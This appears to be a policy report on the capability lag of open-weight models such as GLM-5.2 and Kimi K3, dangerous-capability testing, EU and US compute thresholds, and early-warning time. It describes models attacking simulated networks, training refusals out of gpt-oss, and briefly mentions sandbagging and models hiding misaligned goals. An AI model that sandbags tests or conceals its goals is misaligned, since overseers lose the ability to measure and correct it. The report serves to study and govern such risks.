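| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
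|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, average | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards for these tests. The public versions have those safeguards, so they would be less useful to an attacker. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

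The institutes did not convert the 44-point difference in ExploitBench scores into a lag in months, but CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 allows a rough lower limit. GPT-5.5, which is almost three months older than K3, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in that test, above K3's 32.2%, so K3 was probably at least that far behind. The comparison is approximate because GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports. The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak here because it was copied from Claude, since Anthropic blocks advanced attack requests and a distiller would get few examples to learn from. Exploits may also just be hard to learn.

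K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which is too wide a range to tell much about K3's reliability. The success does show that an open model can now attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once it has initial access. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it.

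In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on an index of cyber tests. This is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, perhaps because of the April advances, though the tests were different. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3, despite this lag, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

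The next table gives the lags for the best open models of their time. CAISI's lags for GLM-5.2 are the differences between that model's release date and the release dates of the models it matched.

| Evaluator and date | Open models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since 2023 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available in 2026 | General | 4 (6 if matched strictly) |
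| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against inferring lags in other fields from its cyber results. The lag in biology could be longer if capability there depends on specialist knowledge, or shorter if the relevant papers are in every developer's pretraining data.

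### What stayed expensive for small groups

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which trail the frontier by months, are large companies that pretrain their own models. CAISI reports that Z.ai's shares were worth $65 billion in July 2026. TinyZero, DeepScaleR and Open-RS improved small models that a large company had already released. Such projects can't bring a frontier capability to the public until a well-funded developer has published a model strong enough to build on, so the $30 and $4,500 training runs don't mean that anyone can now reach the frontier within months at that price.

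A strong base model is still the largest single expense. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026. At DeepSeek V3-Base's price per operation, the final run alone would cost about $10 million, more than 2,000 times as much as DeepScaleR. Epoch AI's much less certain estimate of the computation used for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, is eleven times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. A follower can evidently get close to the leader with far less computation, but still needs more money than a university group has.

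Even a free model can be expensive to use if it is large. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte per parameter, just holding them in memory takes about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A small company could rent these for about $40 an hour, at $2 per chip. Full fine-tuning would take roughly ten times as many chips, by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, although low-rank adapters would avoid most of that.

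Large-scale reinforcement learning is the second expense. DeepScaleR avoided most of this cost by starting from a tiny distilled model, but INTELLECT-3 used as many as 512 chips at once.

Costs rise most steeply when the training problems are long agent tasks, where the model has to use tools for hours. DeepScaleR allowed at most about 24,000 tokens per attempt, while AISI allowed 100 million on its simulated network, about 4,000 times as many. If a group trained a model on such networks with 512 attempts per step, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, each step would cost about $600 with V4 Pro or $24,000 with GLM-5.2 at AISI's costs per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 steps would cost about $600,000 or $24 million. These estimates assume retail prices and full-length attempts, so a careful group could spend much less, but it would also have to build the networks and run a separate copy for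 every attempt.

The rewards are a problem too. If a model earns a reward only for completing all 32 steps, and it always stalls around step 11 as GLM-5.2 did, every attempt scores zero and GRPO provides no training signal. The team would have to reward partial progress, which is possible on a network with numbered steps but harder on a real one. These difficulties may help explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the network, though AISI's evidence for that difference is thin.

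Small groups can still shorten the lag substantially on a narrow test. Epoch AI gives GPQA Diamond scores of 47.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 59.6% for the first version of s1, which started from that model. Claude 3 Opus had reached the Qwen model's score 11 months before s1 came out on 31 January 2025, and OpenAI's o1-mini had passed s1's score less than five months before that date. Training that probably cost under $100 therefore cut the lag on this test by more than half, though there is no comparable result for long tasks.

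### Models that run on one consumer machine

A model that fits on a home computer can spread much further than one that needs 20 data-centre chips, and its users don't depend on rented hardware that a provider could cut off. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card then costing under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It compared them with closed models on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, on the Artificial Analysis index, and on a ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI said the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

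That estimate is more than a year old, and two things suggest that the lag may have grown for demanding work. The best open models are now far too large for such a card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory; K3 would need almost 90 times that at one byte per parameter. Closed frontier models have also moved towards long agent tasks, which Epoch AI's four measures mostly did not test.

At a 2026 conference, the practitioner Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, or late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was already four to six months behind the frontier at release, according to CAISI's matching, so the total lag would be about two years. This is one person's forecast, though Osman called it conservative.

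VibeThinker-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, suggests that the lag will depend heavily on the skill. It beat R1 on AIME 2025, but on GPQA Diamond it scored below o1-preview, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. A model this small may be close to the frontier in competition maths but almost two years behind in scientific knowledge, so a single lag figure for consumer hardware can be very misleading about the risk in any particular field.

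## Which developers must test for dangerous capabilities, and which do

Developers a few months behind the frontier will eventually reach the capabilities that the leading companies test for. Whether anyone checks their models before release depends partly on the law and partly on each developer's choices. The European Union, California and New York use training computation to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. This works reasonably well for a company that gets ahead by training ever larger models, but badly for R1, which gained a great deal from a small amount of extra computation.

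### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. A model normally belongs to the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, usually the company that released it, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover the provider's testing, but the provider does not have to test for dangerous capabilities.

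That duty applies only to the upper tier, models "with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy, puts a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model belongs there because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

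"High impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so in principle a cheaply trained model could qualify on ability alone. But a provider has to notify the Commission only when its model passes a computation threshold, so below that threshold someone else has to notice what the model can do. A provider whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify, and this period often starts before training does, because developers plan large runs in advance. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but it can't avoid the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards.

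These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover developers anywhere who put a model on the EU market, including by uploading it to a public repository. Recalling an uploaded model would achieve little, because people would already have copies. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a law simplifying parts of the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 51 as of that date still has the 10²⁵ threshold.

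Models on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, so later DeepSeek models built on V3-Base would apparently get the same extra time.

### How far R1 was from 10²⁵

The guidelines give two ways to estimate training computation. The first uses the model's design:

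C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For V3-Base, with its 37 billion active parameters, the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second method suits R1's reasoning training better, because much of that work consisted of generating attempts:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed they reached. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU hours come to 5.3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The guidelines use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H100, and the H800's peak is about the same. If the chips had run at peak speed throughout, the reasoning training would have taken 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

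That gives R1 a total of at most 3.8 × 10²⁴, or 38% of the EU threshold. The true figure is lower, since no training run reaches peak speed. Even if DeepSeek had used a faster 8-bit number format throughout, which would double the peak speed, the total would be less than half the threshold. DeepSeek could have done almost 13 times as much reasoning training on V3-Base before reaching 10²⁵.

The table adds two models for comparison, using Epoch AI's estimates, of which the one for GPT-5 is rough.

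| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ (EU) | Share of 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, at most | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 640% | 64% |

Kimi K2.5 came out a year after R1 and was one of the stronger open models of its time, but if this estimate is right, EU law did not automatically require its developer to test it.

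The Commission requires a provider to count the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training data, including samples it discards. The provider can leave out the computation used for failed experiments, separate reward models, publicly available AI-written text and training a teacher model. A company that trains a student on Claude's outputs would therefore count the computation Claude used to write them, but not the far larger amount that Anthropic used to train Claude. The resulting model could be much more capable than one would expect from its official total.

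### Training someone else's model

When someone other than the original developer does the later training, the European Commission says that person becomes the provider of the modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it isn't.

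The cheap projects were far below this limit. DeepScaleR, for example, used 3,800 A100 hours, which at a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to at most 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. One of the guidelines' worked examples is an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which appears to be the general Qwen2.5 model from which DeepScaleR's starting model descends. Training it took about 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP. The limit would be a third of that, 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 13 times DeepScaleR's maximum.

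If the group had been unable to estimate the original figure, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 8 times what it used. The limit would have been 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 780 times what it used, only if the starting model had been a systemic-risk model of unknown size. VibeThinker-1.5B came closer to the limit. It used 3,900 H800 hours, which is at most 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or a quarter of the 5.5 × 10²² limit.

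Neither group would have had to test for dangerous capabilities even if it had crossed the line. Anyone who changes a lower-tier model enough takes on only the lower tier's duties, and only for the modification. If the release is open source, the only duties left are to have a copyright policy and to summarize the training data.

Distillation is even further from the limit. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both take about 6P operations per token, so only the token counts matter when comparing them. To reach the limit by fine-tuning alone, a developer would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which is 6 trillion tokens for a Qwen model pretrained on 18 trillion. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, used three times each, come to about 13 billion tokens, roughly 1/460 of that. Training on them brought a 32-billion-parameter model close to its teacher's performance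 in mathematics.

If another company had downloaded V3-Base and trained it exactly as DeepSeek did to make R1, it would have used at most 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half of the 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would make it a provider under the one-third test. One of the largest jumps in open-model ability so far would therefore have counted as a minor modification.

The Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative and R1's change in capability was plainly significant. The Commission also expects few modifications to pass the test for now, and it says it may change its approach. It reasons that a modification large enough to pass will probably change a model's risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. But the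 provider of a model like V3-Base, which is below 10²⁵, has no duty to assess those risks. In that case, neither the original developer nor the modifier has to test for dangerous capabilities.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and publishes the current ones. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together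 with its affiliates.

Because the definition counts later training, developers will find it harder to avoid by splitting a large run into stages. This makes no difference to R1, whose total training computation is about 1/26 of the threshold. The law also seems to leave a gap when a different company does the later training. If a company fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model that had taken 10²⁶ operations to train, the result would arguably be a frontier model, since the original run counts. But the company that fine-tuned it would not be a frontier developer, because it had used little computation itself.

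New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

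An earlier text published by the New York State Senate covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those. One of the amendments removed distilled models, so the final version covers only models that pass the computation threshold themselves.

The deleted clause would not have covered DeepSeek's small distilled models or DeepScaleR, because their teacher, R1, was far below both limits. It might have covered the models that Chinese companies allegedly trained on Claude's outputs, if the version of Claude they used was large and expensive enough. So removing the clause matters most for large-scale copying of frontier models, where the student model is most likely to learn dangerous capabilities.

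The final act also exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, and it applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

| Law | Training computation | Revenue limit | Distilled models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | None | Covered on the same terms, but the teacher's training doesn't count | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
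| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | $500 million for the heavier duties | No separate rule in the definition | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | In an earlier text, removed from the final one | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Neither state prescribes particular tests. MultiState explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Only a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how the developer decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The developer therefore chooses its own tests, but it breaks the law if it promises tests and doesn't run them.

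Earlier versions of the New York bill were stricter. One would have required outside auditors, and the version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law requires only a report assessing the risk. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, and the threat of bad publicity may have more effect.

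There is no agreement on whether the thresholds are too high or too low. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses risky models.

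The EU's threshold is becoming too low to single out the most advanced models, yet it was too high to include R1. Raising it would free developers of ordinary large models from the duty to test, but it would also free more of the companies that follow the frontier cheaply.

### What companies have promised

Many developers have promised to test for dangerous capabilities even where the law doesn't require it. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to the results, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

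No Chinese developer was on the list. At least one, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised a policy as one of the original sixteen signatories but had not published one that METR counted.

Companies on the list don't necessarily test thoroughly. METR found that all of the twelve policies except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's defined capability thresholds, and that nine set out when or how often the company would test. The policies also cover different dangers. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Meta's and G42's leave out automated AI research, and Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and insecure code.

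Only seven policies committed the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities. xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had made no such commitment. A company that doesn't make this effort can easily miss an ability that cheap reinforcement learning would make reliable.

The policies are also voluntary, and all twelve allow for later changes. SB 53 now gives them some legal force in California, since a large frontier developer has to follow the framework it publishes. In the EU, a developer can show that it meets the upper tier's duties by following a code of practice. Under the code, it must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. A developer below the computation thresholds can choose whether to do any of this.

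### DeepSeek's testing record

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis on FAR.AI's website, argues that developers should test both what a model can do without safeguards and whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, and should publish both sets of results. It compares what several developers had reported by early 2025.

OpenAI had published tests of a version of o1 that rarely refuses and tests of the safeguards on the finished model. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that rarely refuse, but had not reported tests of the finished models' safeguards. Google had reported tests of the safeguards on Gemini 1.5, but not tests of a version that rarely refuses. Meta published one sentence on Llama 3.1, saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Alibaba had published only basic tests of Qwen2.5 with its safeguards in place. The analysis found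 no reported safety evaluation for R1.

A small experiment in the analysis also shows why neither kind of test can replace the other. The researchers gave four models chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge but look harmless enough to get past safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

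| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-4o refused to share it far less often. Knowledge and refusals both matter for a closed model, but knowledge matters much more than refusals for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

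DeepSeek published a safety report with the later version of its R1 paper, which appeared in Nature in September 2025. The report mostly measured refusals, and R1 had already been available for eight months.

The South China Morning Post reported the same month that DeepSeek had also tested its models internally for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves, without publishing the results. The newspaper relied on one unnamed source, which is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek has the staff to run such tests easily and commercial reasons not to publicize a bad result.

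In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that the model's documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run tests and kept them private, and he thinks V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he argues that developers need to be in the habit of testing before their models become dangerous.

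Hashim's argument is sound, but if DeepSeek has run private tests, the results could still lead it to delay a release, remove dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights to itself. The tests would protect the public only if DeepSeek was willing to act on a bad result. Outsiders cannot judge whether it is, and they cannot distinguish a company that ran no tests from one that hid alarming results. A government also could not use private results to prepare for an attack.

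### Tests by outsiders

Outside organisations can also run serious tests on a model without its developer's involvement, and some of this work takes place in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its "red lines" mark capabilities that would justify stopping development or deployment, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards.

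The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and American models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or automated AI research either. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work.

These results are more than a year old and describe models much weaker than those of 2026, but they show that an institution in China can run a broad frontier assessment and publish uncomfortable findings. So the absence of Chinese companies from METR's list is not evidence that nobody in China tests. The laboratory's work also covers biology, which the government measurements of capability lag omit.

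Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested several Chinese open-weight models, and their results on cyberattacks are given earlier. The institutes have become faster, and took only a week to produce their first findings on Kimi K3. Their tests are also more credible than a developer's own because the institutes don't profit from the model, although they may have political reasons to stress a foreign rival's weaknesses.

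The main drawback of testing by government institutes is timing. An institute that waits for the public release of an open-weight model can warn software companies and other governments, but it can't stop the model from spreading, whereas a developer that tests before release can still decide to withhold the model. The institutes also have to choose which models to test, and they choose the strongest and best known, so a small company that retrains one of those models and uploads the result may go unnoticed.

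The academic projects are at the far end of this range. TinyZero, SimpleRL, DeepScaleR and Open-RS became known for their scores on number puzzles and mathematics. Demanding much more testing of models this small would be unreasonable, since a laboratory trial with novices would cost far more than the $4,500 spent on training DeepScaleR.

That excuse holds only if the starting model is weak. The same university group could apply the same methods to a much stronger open-weight model, using low-rank adapters and rented chips. Its training run would still be far below every threshold, and New York's law would exempt it as academic research. The starting model's developer may have tested the original, but not the group's version.

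## How early warning works when a jump comes from a developer that does not test

If the leading companies have already found and reported a dangerous capability, it may not matter much that a follower never tests for it, because the follower's model arrives months after everyone has been warned.

### The case that leaders' tests are enough

Before releasing o1-preview, OpenAI rated its risk "medium", up from "low" for GPT-4o. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it did so because o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, with similar scores. DeepSeek had reported no such test, but anyone who had read OpenAI's results could have guessed that R1 might give experts similar help.

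Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leaders should usually come first. They write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on training computation as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. This has an access effect, which makes any given level of performance cheaper to reach, and a performance effect, which raises what any given budget can buy. The same advance that lets a small developer match last year's best model lets the leader move beyond it, so the leader keeps reaching new capabilities first.

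Their figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a developer with 1% of the leader's budget would take about three and a half years to reach the level the leader has now.

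Followers in language modelling have needed only months to catch up, partly because a company can avoid much of the cost by downloading a strong base model or training on a rival's outputs. Pilz and colleagues at first assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves, but later relax this assumption. Using other developers' models shortens the warning, but the leader still reaches a new capability first.

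AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and the most capable models have consistently been closed. An opinion piece in Semafor, written a week after Kimi K3 came out, argued that China's open models did not yet appear capable of much damage and that governments should prepare for stronger ones instead of trying to ban them.

### The warning-time condition

Suppose defenders learn of a dangerous capability at time t_d, the leader releases its model at t_r, and a follower makes the capability widely available at t_f. The warning time is

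W = t_f − t_d = (t_f − t_r) + (t_r − t_d) = L + E

where L is the capability lag and E is the time between detection and the leader's release. Early warning works if

W > R

where R is the time defenders need to prepare. E is negative if the discovery comes after the release. A discovery that the leader keeps to itself does not start the clock, because nobody else can act on it.

Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The table shows the buffer for AISI's cyber lag of 4 to 7 months.

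| When defenders learn of the capability | E (months) | W if the lag is 4 months | W if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month before the leader's release | +1 | 5 | 8 |
| On the day of the release | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Three months after the release | −3 | 1 | 4 |

If defenders need six months, a seven-month lag gives them enough time, provided they hear by the day of release. With a four-month lag, the leader would have to warn them more than two months before releasing its model.

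How long defenders need depends on the threat and on what they have to change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also advises them to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, which will take most organisations much longer. In biology, Toner's examples of useful preparation include stockpiles of protective equipment and a universal flu vaccine, which could take many years to develop. A lag of 4 to 7 months is therefore more than enough time to install a patch, but far too little to develop a new kind of vaccine.

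Recent events suggest that R is large even in cyber. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Lambert takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

Governments and developers can improve the odds by increasing L or E or reducing R. Toner favours modest delays before open release, which increase L, and better forecasts of specific capabilities, which increase E. She opposes trying to stop the spread for good. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling, so controls would have to cover more and more people and smaller and smaller computers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) focus on adaptation, which means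 reducing the harm from a capability once it has spread. They argue that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### Where the argument fails

**The leader's test comes late or misses something.** On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

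AISI published this about three months after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so E for this finding was roughly −3 months. Defenders had already received more general warnings in April, after the advances by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on this network did not show how close the next model was. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, about as long as the lag itself, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

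AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than it observed. But there are also reasons not to read too much into the results, since the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Even a timely test can leave the most important question open. The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's tests did not establish whether o1-preview could help a novice create a weapon. If OpenAI doesn't know this about its own model, nobody can infer it for R1 from those tests.

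**The leader keeps the result to itself.** A company may fear bad publicity or not want to advertise a weapon. If it also uses the model only internally, the first public sign of the capability could be a follower's release, and W would be zero. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require leading developers to share what they find. Such a rule would help only if the company had tested the model properly.

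**The lag is shorter than the time needed to respond.** OpenAI's September tests gave four months' notice of R1 because o1-preview already had much of the relevant ability. But on AIME, R1 matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only in December. Any danger that first appeared in the full version would have come with less than two months' notice.

**A small developer trains a narrow skill that no leader has tested.** Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but they make an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took and a hundred-thousandth of the EU's upper-tier threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a similar model of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could significantly help someone develop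 a biological weapon. Testing a leader's chatbot would reveal nothing about such a model. Specialised models also spread beyond their developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) records that a group of researchers had reproduced AlphaFold's abilities and released the result as OpenFold by November 2022.

**A new method starts outside the leading companies.** Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This is the most serious failure of early warning because anyone who has the weights can apply the technique as soon as it is public, which leaves almost no lag. The TinyZero group needed only four days to apply R1's recipe to a small model. The leading companies' earlier tests would not have included the new technique, so they would have given no warning of what it could do.

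None of these examples is a confirmed case of a dangerous capability appearing first at a developer that did not test. OpenAI had trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning before DeepSeek released one. AlphaFold, a scientific tool that shows how little computation a new biological capability can need, came from a leading company. The large jumps in cyber capability that AISI has reported came from closed models. But government institutes concentrate on well-known general models, so they would probably miss a specialised chemistry or biology model from an obscure developer, or a hacking model that a criminal group had trained for its own use. The record therefore supports the leaders-first view for general models but is much weaker evidence about specialised ones.

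### Capability and behaviour

A leader's test can support a guess about what an equally capable model could do, but it is much weaker evidence of what that model will do. In FAR.AI's experiment, GPT-4o and o1, both from the same company, showed about the same chemistry knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered far more of the dangerous requests. Differences between companies can be larger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind in safety.

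Some people who worry about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, expect clear cases to appear first in weaker systems, which may be worse at hiding such goals or may come from developers who train them less carefully. If they are right, the first clear case could well appear in a follower's model, and clean test results from a leading developer would not rule it out. A weak misaligned model would be a useful warning, since it could do little damage, but only if somebody examined it.

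A model's behaviour can also distort its scores on capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, because the model may have refused some questions or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A leading developer's results don't help with this check either, because one model may sandbag when another does not.

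Toner explicitly leaves the risk of losing control of AI out of her argument for adaptation. She points out that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that a leading developer might recognise that a model is uncontrollable and decide not to deploy it, but falling costs would still let a growing number of developers build a similar one.

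### Testing a model after further training

One remedy is for a developer to modify its model as an attacker would and test the result before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could train an existing model further but could not build one of that quality from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without harming its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

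The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could use a web browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its cyber scores barely changed, and on five simulated networks every model failed completely without hints. Overall, the retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. OpenAI cites these findings among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

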